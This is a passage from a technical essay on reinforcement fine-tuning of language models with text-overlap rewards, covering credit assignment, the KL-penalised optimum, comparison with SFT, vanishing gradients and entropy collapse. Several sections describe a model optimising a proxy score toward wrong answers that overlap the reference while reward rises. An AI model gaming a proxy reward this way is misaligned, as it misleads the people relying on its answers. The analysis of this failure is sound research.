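An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. In the REINFORCE gradient that Wang and colleagues write out, the reward for the whole answer therefore multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability. GRPO likewise applies a single advantage to every token in an answer. When the model samples the near-copy, "raises" gets as much credit as "drug", although "raises" is the only word that lowered the score.

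PPO's value model can divide the credit more finely. If its predictions are perfect, it predicts a score of 0.49 before the first word. Three of the four answers begin "The drug", and their average score, weighted by probability, is 0.62, so "The" has an advantage of +0.13. The next informative word is the verb. "Raises" leads to a score of 0.80, an advantage of +0.18, while "lowers" has an advantage of +0.38 and "affects" has −0.22. The value model isolates the effect of the important word, but "raises" is still rewarded because the model predicts ROUGE-L.

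*On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that when a reward raises one token's logit, every other token's probability falls by the same proportion. Suppose that after "The drug", the model gives "raises" a probability of 0.40, "lowers" 0.10 and "affects" 0.50. An update that increases "raises" to 0.52 reduces "lowers" to 0.08. Updates that reduce "affects" restore some of the probability "lowers" lost, but they increase "raises" by the same proportion. As long as "raises" has a positive advantage, "lowers" can become more likely relative to "raises" only when the model samples "lowers", and every update that rewards "raises" makes that rarer.

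### Effects on other questions

The four answers don't really have separate logits. One set of weights produces all the model's answers to all questions, so an update on one question can change the answer to another. If training on answer $y$ to question $x$ takes a step of size $\eta$, the log-probability of answer $y'$ to question $x'$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x') \approx \eta\,\hat A\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\cdot\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

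where $\hat A$ is the advantage of $y$. The dot product is positive if the same changes to the weights would make both answers more probable. Rewarding "The drug raises blood pressure" can therefore also make the model more likely to write "raises" about a different drug, whose reference answer nobody has compared with anything.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, uses Ren and Sutherland's fuller version of this formula. It applies the formula only to the first token of the answer, because the effects become complicated over a whole sequence. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites Ren and Sutherland's further finding that the relative influence of one input on others stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. If so, two questions closely linked at the start of training probably remain linked.

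A common warning is that a proxy reward can push a model in "unintended directions", and here the direction can be defined precisely. It is the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ weighted by advantage. It differs from the intended direction to the extent that the scores, measured from their average, differ from the quality we want. Because the model uses the same weights for every question, this difference also affects its answers to questions outside the training data.

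### The optimum under a KL penalty

Without a KL penalty, the best possible model under the reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*). With a similarity score, that answer is normally the reference itself, so the best model would always output the reference.

With the penalty, training maximises

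$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and the question $x$ is left out to save space. The probabilities must also sum to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the solution. It adds a term $\lambda\big(\sum_y \pi(y) - 1\big)$ for the constraint, differentiates with respect to $\pi(y)$ and sets the result to zero:

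$$R(y) - \beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\Big) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\big(R(y)/\beta\big)$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The new probability is proportional to the starting probability times $\exp(\text{score}/\beta)$. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this formula to statistical physics and to control theory from the 2000s. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) built DPO on it in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

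Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior belief and the score as the evidence. A ROUGE-L of 0.80 for a wrong answer is then misleading evidence, and a smaller $\beta$ gives it more weight.

Only differences between scores affect the probabilities. Adding 0.3 to every answer's score multiplies every term by the same factor, which $Z$ cancels, as Rafailov and colleagues prove for any reward. Scores that cluster near zero, as sentence-level BLEU often does, differ little and so may barely shift the probabilities. If the best answer to a question scores 0.05 and the worst 0.01, then at $\beta = 0.25$ the ratio of the best answer's probability to the worst's rises by only 17 per cent.

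### A worked example

For the four answers about the drug, the optimum at two strengths of the penalty is:

| Answer | Score | Start | $\beta = 0.25$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong near-copy | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Right paraphrase | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Reference answer | 1 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Vague answer | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| **Mean score** | | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
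| **Share of right answers** | | 55% | 44% | 65% |

At $\beta = 0.25$, the mean score rises from 0.49 to 0.72 while the share of right answers falls from 55 to 44 per cent. Only answers that score above $\beta \log Z$, here 0.60, become more probable. The near-copy scores above this threshold and the paraphrase scores below it, so the model shifts towards the near-copy. With a weaker penalty, $\beta = 0.1$, the share of right answers recovers to 65 per cent because the reference answer now makes up most of the output. The paraphrase, which was originally half of the output, has almost disappeared.

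The recovery depends on the 5 per cent chance that the starting model gave to the reference answer. The formula multiplies starting probabilities, so an answer that starts at zero stays at zero. Suppose the model never writes the reference and the starting probabilities are 0.20 for the near-copy, 0.50 for the paraphrase and 0.30 for the vague answer. The share of right answers then falls from 50 per cent to 25 per cent at $\beta = 0.25$ and to 3 per cent at $\beta = 0.1$. The mean score still rises, from 0.46 to 0.62 and then to 0.78. At $\beta = 0.1$, the near-copy has 94 per cent of the probability.

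These numbers are only illustrative, and other starting probabilities would give other results. But long reference answers resemble the case in which the model never writes the reference. *Targeting Misalignment* (Liu, Khajavi and colleagues, 2025) prints four answers of a few sentences each, with log-probabilities between −262 and −462 under the starting model. Even the most probable of these has a chance of less than one in $10^{113}$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the formula multiplies the probability of an answer with a perfect score by about 7 times as much as that of an answer scoring 0.80, which is too little to matter when the starting probability is so low. Near-copies of a long text are improbable too, so the wrong answers that gain probability would be looser ones that share many phrases with the reference but get a fact wrong.

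The table also roughly shows how training without any penalty would progress over time. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) describes an idealised process in which each answer's probability grows at a rate equal to its advantage. After time $t$, that probability is proportional to its starting value times $\exp(t \times \text{score})$, so $t$ takes the place of $1/\beta$, and the two columns are snapshots at $t = 4$ and $t = 10$. The reward climbs throughout, while correctness first falls and then recovers. According to the paper, ordinary gradient updates don't follow this process exactly. They change the probabilities of rare answers more slowly, as the logit rates above show, so the reference would take longer to catch up.

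Real training can miss the optimum for other reasons. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that PPO-style methods only approximate the penalised objective. The derivation also assumes that the model can represent any set of probabilities. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when it can't, and $\beta$ is small, training tends to concentrate probability on a few high-scoring outputs. Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing a bad target from failing to reach a good one. In the worked example, the target is bad at $\beta = 0.25$, so a better optimiser would only reach it more reliably.

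### What SFT does instead

SFT doesn't need the model to sample the reference answer. It follows $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$ directly, however small the probability of $y^*$ is. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, make the comparison exact by rewriting the SFT gradient as a policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbb{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

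SFT is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, weighted by $1/\pi_\theta$ to compensate for how rarely a match occurs. If the model writes the reference 5 per cent of the time, SFT's gradient is 20 times as large as that of reinforcement learning with the unweighted reward. With a long reference answer, the model would in practice never sample a match during reinforcement learning, while SFT would still have its full gradient. *GFT* (2026) derives the same equivalence and therefore calls SFT a degenerate form of reinforcement learning.

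The two methods also treat the wrong verb differently. After "The drug", SFT increases the logit of "lowers" and reduces those of "raises" and "affects" in proportion to their probabilities. SFT therefore penalizes the word that makes the near-copy wrong, whereas ROUGE-L rewards it. Neither method favors the correct paraphrase, and SFT teaches the model to begin with "The" instead of "Blood".

Wu and colleagues consider the weight $1/\pi_\theta$ a defect because it makes the gradient huge and unstable when the model assigns the reference a very low probability. Their alternative, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's term by its current probability. They trained a maths model with 1.5 billion parameters on 100,000 worked solutions and tested it on five maths benchmarks. Its average accuracy rose from 15.9 to 18.0 per cent with SFT and to 31.6 per cent with DFT. SFT lowered accuracy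 on three of the five benchmarks, including OlympiadBench.

Training at full strength towards a fixed text can also do harm. But the gain from DFT may not carry over to questions where the reference corrects a false belief. If the model gives "lowers" a probability of 0.10, DFT trains on that word at a tenth of full strength, even though it is the most important word for the model to learn.

### When the mismatch is harmless

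At the optimum, a proxy reward raises the share of right answers if the average of $\exp(R/\beta)$ is higher over the starting model's right answers than over the rest. In the first example, these averages are 8.9 and 13.7 at $\beta = 0.25$, so the share falls. At $\beta = 0.1$ they are about 2,040 and 1,360, so it rises.

With one short correct answer and an exact-match reward, the condition holds as long as the model sometimes gives that answer. More generally, a reliable right-or-wrong check makes the expected reward equal to the probability of a right answer. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) starts from this equality. If such a check gave 1 to the paraphrase and the reference and 0 to the other two answers, the share of right answers at $\beta = 0.25$ would rise from 55 to over 98 per cent. The paraphrase would remain ten times as common as the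 reference, because both would have the same score.

Partial credit is also safe if the score ranks every right answer that the model is likely to give above every wrong one. Scoring errors matter little for answers the model almost never gives. For example, ROUGE-L's score of 0.80 for "The drug raises blood pressure" would hardly matter if the model were already almost certain to answer that the drug lowers it. The same score can therefore be safe for a model that reliably answers correctly on a subject and harmful for one that doesn't, but updates to shared weights can later make a rare error common.

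### Finding where score and model conflict

If the harm depends on both the score and the model, it makes sense to compare the two before training. Liu and colleagues (December 2025) do this for learned reward models. Where the reward and the starting model strongly disagree, the reward may be correcting the model, or both may lack the relevant information, which they call "shared ignorance". In one of their examples, the reward model, whose training data had not covered environmental harm, gave a score of 3.91 to instructions for secretly dumping toxic chemicals.

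Their method samples several answers to each question from the starting model and computes two measures. One is the Proxy-Policy Alignment Conflict Score (PACS) of each answer:

$$\text{PACS}(x,y) = \left|\frac{R(x,y)-\mu_R}{\sigma_R} - \frac{\log \pi_0(y \mid x)-\mu_\pi}{\sigma_\pi}\right|$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations over the sampled answers to that question. The other measure, which they call the Kendall-Tau distance, compares how the reward and the model rank all $N$ answers:

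$$\text{K-T}(x) = \frac{C-D}{\tfrac12 N(N-1)}$$

$C$ counts the pairs of answers that the two rank in the same order, and $D$ counts the pairs they rank in opposite order. Despite the name, a high value means agreement, with 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. If a question has a low K-T value and a high average PACS, people label all its sampled answers. The new labels improve the reward model, which PPO then uses for training.

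These formulas don't require a learned reward, so they also work with a similarity score. For the four answers about the drug, K-T is −1 because ROUGE-L ranks them in exactly the reverse order of their starting probabilities. The average PACS is 1.7, higher than any threshold in the paper's main results. But the reference has the highest PACS, at 2.9, and the correct paraphrase is next, at 2.2. The wrong near-copy, which does the damage, has the lowest, at 0.5. A reviewer who saw only the answers with the highest PACS would miss the near-copy, so it is important to send all the answers for review. Another weakness is that long answers have low log-probabilities whatever their content, so PACS will partly pick out long answers with high scores and short ones with low scores.

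Liu and colleagues tested the method on safety and on helpfulness, starting each time from a model with 6.9 billion parameters and a reward model with one billion. For safety, they trained the two models on mostly different categories of harm, so that each had gaps. Stronger reward models or GPT-4o provided the labels in place of humans. On a safety scale where lower is better, PPO scored 3.92 with the original reward, −3.53 with GPT-4o's labels on the strongest conflicts, and −1.46 with its labels on the same number of randomly chosen pairs. On a helpfulness scale where higher is better, PPO scored −2.32 with the original reward, 3.31 with labels on the strongest conflicts, and 1.06 with labels on random pairs.

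Conflict selection beat random selection at every threshold tested, which is good evidence that the conflicts are informative. The size of the benefit is less clear, because the random baseline also improved at higher thresholds, from 2.04 to −1.46 on the safety task, even though higher thresholds select fewer pairs. Fewer random labels shouldn't help that much, so something other than the selection must account for part of the improvement.

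## Why learning stalls: weak gradients, lost exploration and local optima

When the reward stops rising well below the best possible score, the model may be stuck in a local optimum, which is the explanation people often give. Weak gradients and lost exploration can look the same on a reward curve, but they need different remedies.

- At a **local optimum**, no small change to the weights raises the expected reward, although a better setting exists further away.
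- On a **plateau**, small changes would still help, but the gradient is so weak that training makes no visible progress.
- With **lost exploration**, the model practically never samples an answer better than its usual one. PPO estimates its gradient from samples, so an answer that never turns up can't be reinforced, even if the exact gradient favours it.

### A plateau with two answers

Suppose a model gives one of two answers to a question. It has settled on "The drug raises blood pressure", which has a probability of 0.999 and is wrong, but is close enough to the reference answer to get a ROUGE-L score of 0.8. The reference answer scores 1 but has a probability of only 0.001. That probability is not extreme, since even a fairly predictable answer of thirty tokens can be that rare.

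The expected score is 0.8002, so the better answer has an advantage of 0.1998. If each answer has its own logit, the gradient on the better answer's logit is $0.001 \times 0.1998 \approx 0.0002$. SFT's gradient on the same logit is one minus that answer's probability, or 0.999, which is about 5,000 times as large.

The gradient still points toward the better answer, so this is a plateau and not a local optimum. With exact gradients and steps of size 1, reinforcement learning would take about 2,500 steps to make the better answer as likely as the mediocre one, while SFT would take four. Halving the better answer's starting probability would double the number of steps for reinforcement learning but hardly change it for SFT.

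Sampling makes the problem worse because a group of 64 sampled answers has only about a 6 per cent chance ($1 - 0.999^{64}$) of including the better answer at least once. In the other 94 per cent of groups, all scores are equal, so every GRPO advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update. When the better answer appears exactly once, dividing by the standard deviation gives it an advantage of about 7.9. GRPO's average push on the better answer is therefore roughly forty times the 0.0002 above, but it comes entirely from about one group in sixteen.

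With a KL penalty, the curve can also go flat because the model has reached the optimum of the penalised objective. If these are the starting model's probabilities, that optimum multiplies the odds of the better answer by $\exp(0.2/\beta)$. This raises its probability to only 0.2 per cent at $\beta = 0.25$ and to 13 per cent at $\beta = 0.04$.

### The vanishing-gradient theorem

The gradient in the example is small because nearly every sampled answer has the same score. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that this holds for any model that turns logits into token probabilities with the usual softmax function. For a question $x$ and rewards between −1 and 1, their bound is

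$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\| \;\le\; 6\,L_{\text{out}}\,\gamma(x;\theta)\cdot \text{STD}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]^{2/3}$$

$V(x;\theta)$ is the expected reward, $L_{\text{out}}$ is the length of the answer in tokens, and STD is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own answers. $\gamma(x;\theta)$ measures how strongly the logits can respond to a change in the weights and is unrelated to PPO's discount factor. The average reward doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the gradient vanishes when all the answers get the same reward, whether it is high or low.

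The proof uses a distance $c$ to split the answers into those whose reward lies within $c$ of the average and those further away. By Chebyshev's inequality, the distant answers have a total probability of at most $\text{STD}^2/c^2$, so they contribute at most $4L_{\text{out}}\gamma\,\text{STD}^2/c^2$ to the gradient. For the rest, choosing one token over another can change the expected reward by at most $2c$, which limits their contribution to $2L_{\text{out}}\gamma c$. Setting $c = \text{STD}^{2/3}$ makes both terms proportional to $\text{STD}^{2/3}$, and their sum is $6L_{\text{out}}\gamma\,\text{STD}^{2/3}$.

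An appendix extends the result to PPO. The clipped objective adds a term that grows with the distance between the current model and the model that generated the batch, and this term is zero at the start of each cycle.

The bound is loose. In the two-answer example, where the standard deviation is 0.0063, the bound is about 0.2 but the true length of the gradient is 0.0003. For an answer of sixty tokens with $\gamma = 1$, the bound falls below 1 only when the standard deviation is under 0.00015. The theorem shows that learning must eventually stop as scores become equal, but not how often this happens in practice.

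### PPO on text-overlap scores

Razin and colleagues ran PPO on GRUE, Ramamurthy and colleagues' benchmark of seven text-generation tasks. Six of the seven rewards compare the output with stored text, which makes the evidence unusually direct. The starting models were GPT-2 and T5-base, two small models that had not been trained to follow instructions. The table gives the average reward on the training data.

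| Task | Reward | Start | PPO | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | ROUGE-L | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.493 |
| ToTTo (describing a table) | BLEU | 0.024 | 0.098 | 0.305 |
| CommonGen (sentences from given words) | METEOR | 0.130 | 0.163 | 0.224 |
| CNN/Daily Mail (summaries) | METEOR | 0.227 | 0.260 | 0.279 |
| IWSLT 2017 (translation) | BLEU | 0.175 | 0.239 | 0.226 |
| DailyDialog (conversation) | METEOR | 0.191 | 0.224 | 0.189 |
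| IMDB (film reviews) | sentiment classifier | 0.831 | 0.890 | 0.880 |

METEOR is another overlap score that also accepts word stems and synonyms. On NarrativeQA, PPO with ROUGE-L as the reward did not improve ROUGE-L, while SFT more than quadrupled it without using ROUGE-L in training.

The first three tasks also had many inputs with almost no spread in reward. Razin and colleagues estimated the spread beforehand from ten answers to each of 5,000 training inputs. The starting models often continued the input text instead of doing the task, so all ten answers scored about equally badly. On NarrativeQA, the spread for an input correlated at 0.48 with how much PPO changed that input's reward, compared with 0.05 for SFT. On CommonGen, the correlation for PPO was only 0.18, so small spread explains less there.

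These correlations don't rule out lost exploration as the real cause. If good answers never appear among the samples, the scores are similar and the gradient estimates are poor. Razin and colleagues therefore moved to small classification problems, where a program can compute the exact gradient from the reward of every label. They first trained networks on images or sentence pairs that each had several randomly chosen labels, then assigned a reward of +1 to a single label for each example and −1 to all others. For a tenth of the examples in the image experiments, the label with the +1 reward was not among the earlier ones, so the network gave almost all its probability on those examples to labels with the same low reward.

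Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on those examples in 5,000 passes over the data, while SFT reached the maximum quickly. The result was the same when wrong labels earned 0.5 instead of −1. A plateau can therefore stall learning even when exploration doesn't fail. For a simplified linear model, Razin and colleagues prove that the time to learn the correct label grows at least as fast as $1/\text{STD}^2$ for reinforcement learning, but no faster than $\ln(1/\text{STD})$ for SFT. The two-answer example shows the same gap, with 2,500 steps for reinforcement learning and four for SFT.

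### What a short SFT phase changes

Raising the learning rate did not compensate for small gradients on NarrativeQA, where a tenfold increase lowered the final reward from 0.101 to 0.012. The learning rate multiplies the update from the whole batch, so questions with a near-zero gradient still contribute almost nothing compared with the others. Adam, the standard optimiser, has the same limitation because it rescales the combined gradient. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, gave a final reward of 0.077 at best, and a bonus for more random output gave 0.080.

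SFT followed by PPO reached 0.537, better than the 0.493 from SFT alone. On ToTTo, the combination reached 0.342, compared with 0.095 for PPO alone. On NarrativeQA, PPO still reached 96 per cent of the reward it achieved after full SFT when the SFT phase used only 1 per cent of the labelled inputs and 40 per cent of the usual steps.

A few labelled examples can teach the model to answer questions instead of continuing the text, though they can't teach it the answers to thousands of other questions. Once it tries to answer, some attempts score better than others, and PPO can learn from the differences. Current instruction-tuned models already answer questions, so the cause of stalling that dominated on GRUE is probably less common today. But when a model gives the same wrong answer to a question every time, PPO still has no score differences to learn from on that question.

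### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

PPO uses the size of the differences between scores, so a correct ranking is not enough. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) work out the consequences for learned reward models in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They call a reward accurate if it ranks pairs of answers correctly. They define reward variance as the square of the standard deviation above, which is also half the expected squared difference between the scores of two sampled answers.

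They first prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the average variance to the power −1/3. The earlier theorem didn't establish this, because a gradient that is small at the start could grow quickly. The new proof shows that when variance is low, the higher derivatives are small too, so the model can't leave the flat region quickly. They also prove, for models with a separate logit per answer, that a perfectly accurate reward can take arbitrarily long to improve the answers, even where an almost entirely inaccurate one works quickly. The accurate reward in the proof ranks every answer correctly but gives nearly equal scores to those the model is likely to produce.

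To test this, they trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong reward model as the ground truth in place of human judgement. They made a copy of it that kept its ranking but squeezed the differences between scores. The copy had perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.111, and the model improved much more slowly with it than with five learned reward models. Those had variances from 0.314 to 0.630 but ordered only 59 to 66 per cent of the model's own answers correctly. For the first couple of passes over the data, some learned reward models even improved true quality more than the original ground truth did. With longer training, this advantage disappeared, because true quality levelled off sooner with the learned reward models and could then fall.

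Across all the rewards, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true quality after one pass. This correlation was calculated from only a handful of rewards, one of which was constructed to have low variance. In another experiment, which used public reward models, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score but not in true quality, because it was inaccurate.

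The same trade-off arises between similarity scores. In the previous section's example, the model never writes the reference answer, and produces the near-copy 20 per cent of the time, the right paraphrase 50 and the vague answer 30. Exact match then has zero variance, so the model learns nothing from it. ROUGE-L has a standard deviation of 0.17, which is enough for training to move quickly, but it moves towards the near-copy. Partial credit removes the plateau, but whether this helps depends on which answers get the credit.

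Reward variance also depends on the model being trained. Razin and colleagues prove that which of two rewards trains a model better can depend on the starting model, and they find the same in experiments with several models. A similarity score that works for one model may therefore give another only weak gradients on the same questions.

### Why exact gradients reach the best answer

In the two-answer example, exact gradients eventually reach the better answer. This isn't obvious in general, because the expected reward is not a concave function of the logits, and non-concave functions can have local optima. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proves that exact gradient ascent still converges to the global optimum when every choice has a separate logit, but the result doesn't bound how long this takes.

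Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, supplied a rate. For a single choice between answers, they show that

$$\left\|\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r]\right\| \;\ge\; \pi_\theta(a^*)\,\big(r(a^*) - \mathbb{E}[r]\big)$$

where $a^*$ is the best answer. The gradient can be zero only if the model already has the maximum reward or gives the best answer a probability of exactly zero, and softmax never gives an exact zero. So there are no inferior local optima. From this inequality they derive that the shortfall in reward after $t$ steps is at most $1/(c^2t)$, where $c$ is the lowest probability that the best answer has during training. They also prove that no better rate than $1/t$ is possible without changing the objective.

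The guarantee's practical value depends on the constant $c$. With $c = 0.001$, the bound is a million divided by $t$, so it is uninformative for the first million steps. Mei and colleagues also show why the bound must depend on the best answer's probability. If three answers have rewards 5, 4 and 4, and the best has a small probability $2\epsilon$, the expected reward is almost 1 below the maximum, but the gradient's norm is at most $3\epsilon$.

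The best answer can also become less likely during training. In another of their examples, three answers have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. Training converges quickly if their starting probabilities are 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94. If the first two probabilities are swapped, the second-best answer's logit initially rises more than four times as fast as the best answer's. The model then moves first to the answer worth 0.9 and reaches a plateau there, much as a model trained on ROUGE-L may move first to the near-copy.

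Learning can take far longer when it involves many successive choices. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023), a review, cites a proof that softmax policy gradient can take exponential time or worse just to get within a constant distance of the optimum. Mei and colleagues prove that adding a bonus for randomness makes convergence exponentially fast, although to the optimum of an objective that includes the bonus.

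### What sampling and shared weights change

These guarantees assume exact gradients. If an answer has a probability of one in a million and a training run draws only a few thousand samples, the run will most likely end without sampling it, so convergence in the limit is irrelevant.

They also assume a separate logit for each answer, but language models use one set of weights for all questions. Agarwal and colleagues note that a model with such restrictions may be unable to represent the best policy. Shared weights can also create true local optima. In a made-up example, a model with a single weight $w$ answers one question correctly with probability $\sigma(-w)$ and each of two others with probability $\sigma(w-6)$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. Only correct answers score.

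The average score over the three questions is 0.32 at $w = -3$, 0.05 at $w = 3$ and 0.64 at $w = 9$. Gradient ascent from $w = -3$ therefore lowers $w$ further, and the model perfects its answer to the first question but never learns the other two. Without a penalty, $w$ keeps falling indefinitely. A small KL penalty stops it at a finite value, which is a true local optimum. More samples wouldn't help, because even the exact gradient points away from $w = 9$.

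A real language model has billions of weights, so changing several together might improve the reward even when changing any one alone would not. Confirming a local optimum would require the exact gradient over all possible answers, which nobody can compute. When a fine-tuning run stalls, it is safer to suspect a plateau or lost exploration first, because the spread of scores and repeated sampling can provide evidence for either.

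### The dispute over machine translation

Translation researchers argued about lost exploration before PPO became common for language models. Choshen, Fox and colleagues studied REINFORCE with a single reference translation per sentence in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019). In a simulation, they started with a trained translation model's probabilities for about 30,000 possible next tokens. The target token had a reward of 2, the ten tokens that were initially most likely had a reward of 1, and the rest had 0.

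The target became the most likely token within 100,000 steps only if it started out ranked second. If it started below fourth, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps, roughly the number in a real training run. When the real model's first choice was wrong, the target ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

Meanwhile, the tokens that were already likely became even more likely. The two-answer example shows how this happens when training uses the raw score without subtracting the expected score. A sample of the mediocre answer changes the better answer's logit by −0.0008, and a sample of the better answer changes it by +0.999. The average change is still +0.0002, but 999 out of 1,000 updates lower the better answer's logit. Choshen and colleagues call the resulting concentration of probability the peakiness effect.

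They then trained a real German–English system. A reward based on BLEU raised its test score from 30.31 to 30.73. A constant reward of 1, which carries no information about translation quality, raised it to 30.72. They concluded that the gain may have come partly from the sharper probabilities rather than from the reward.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, replied that the first experiment had left little to learn. They repeated it with a model already trained on the same kind of text, and again found gains of about half a point at most. They then adapted a model trained on other text, using BLEU as the reward:

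| Training | In-domain BLEU | New-domain BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward minus its running average | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training, five samples | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| SFT on the new references | – | 29.38 |

Minimum risk training compares several sampled translations of one sentence, somewhat like GRPO. Kiegeland and Kreutzer found that, in the new domain, the constant reward sharpened the probabilities more than any BLEU-based reward but did not improve translation. A higher sampling temperature moved more target tokens out of the lowest ranks, and subtracting the average reward also helped.

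The reply shows that the reward can matter. It doesn't refute the point about rare tokens, because all these methods would fail from random weights, according to the paper itself, and SFT on the same references still did better. PPO and GRPO avoid part of the original problem by subtracting an expected score. Under a constant reward, GRPO's advantages are zero, and PPO's should shrink towards zero as the value model learns. But neither method can reinforce a word that the model doesn't sample.

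### Entropy collapse

Recent work on language models describes the same sharpening as entropy collapse. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. For the token at position $t$, in the form that *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses, it is

$$\mathcal{H}_t = -\sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

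where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69, and probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001 give 0.008.

*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) tracks how each update changes this quantity, using a first-order approximation. If every token has its own logit and training takes a small step of size $\eta$, the change is

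$$\Delta \mathcal{H} \approx -\eta \sum_{v} \pi(v)^2\,\hat A(v)\,\big(\log \pi(v) + \mathcal{H}\big)$$

Rewarding a token therefore lowers the entropy if the token's probability is above $e^{-\mathcal{H}}$, and raises it if the probability is below. With the earlier probabilities of 0.40 for "raises", 0.10 for "lowers" and 0.50 for "affects", the threshold is 0.39, so rewarding "raises" reduces the entropy, while rewarding "lowers" would increase it. Samples consist mostly of likely tokens, so most rewarded tokens have probabilities above the threshold. As the entropy falls, the model samples alternatives less often, which leaves fewer chances to reinforce a better one. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps while the agent stopped exploring.

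A model that has learned the right answer should be more certain of it, so a fall in entropy is not always a problem. *Long-MDR* (2026), on training research agents that work with text and images, therefore diagnoses premature collapse only when entropy keeps falling and the reward has levelled off. It then returns to a checkpoint from before the collapse and resumes with a lower learning rate and a stronger entropy bonus. The distinction matters even more when the reward is a similarity score with no KL penalty. The optimum is then a model that always writes the reference and so has zero entropy, which means that whether a collapse is harmful depends on the answer the model collapses to.

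Learning can plateau when a model loses exploration. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), experiments from 2025 found that models trade entropy for accuracy early in training, and that the loss of entropy then prevents further gains. The survey adds that a fixed entropy bonus is not enough to prevent this. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites an analysis in which less gradient remains for further training when outputs lose diversity.

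Researchers disagree about the main cause of entropy collapse. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) lists three explanations (the bias from PPO's clipping, the geometry of the network and the dynamics of training) and proposes a gradual build-up of variance instead. The clipping bias favours tokens that are already likely. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the objective rewards raising a token's probability from 0.50 to as much as 0.60 in one cycle, but from 0.01 to only 0.012. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that GRPO's objective leads to collapse, while two later variants, DAPO and GSPO, partly preserve entropy. It also finds that numerical precision affects the outcome, so two runs with the same reward and algorithm could lose entropy at different rates.

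Most of this work uses GRPO or its variants with a program that marks answers right or wrong. The mechanism doesn't depend on the kind of reward, but a similarity score may change how the stall looks. When a right-or-wrong check fails every answer in a group, the rewards are identical and produce no update. BLEU and ROUGE-L still give different scores to wrong answers with slightly different wording, and GRPO enlarges those differences. A model that no longer produces any correct answers can therefore keep receiving sizeable updates, and its reward can keep rising, as it learns which wrong wording overlaps most with the reference.

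## What a reward curve that rises and falls can show

If the average similarity score climbs for 200 steps and then drops, the model has moved away from the weights that produced the peak. A model at a local optimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves, would have a flat reward curve, because the gradient there is zero and pushes the model back if it moves slightly away.

Gradient ascent can't cause the drop either, if the gradients are exact and the steps are small. Let $J(\theta)$ be the objective, $g$ its exact gradient, and $L$ a limit on how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. A step of size $\eta$ then satisfies

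$$J(\theta + \eta g) \;\ge\; J(\theta) + \eta\Big(1 - \frac{\eta L}{2}\Big)\|g\|^2$$

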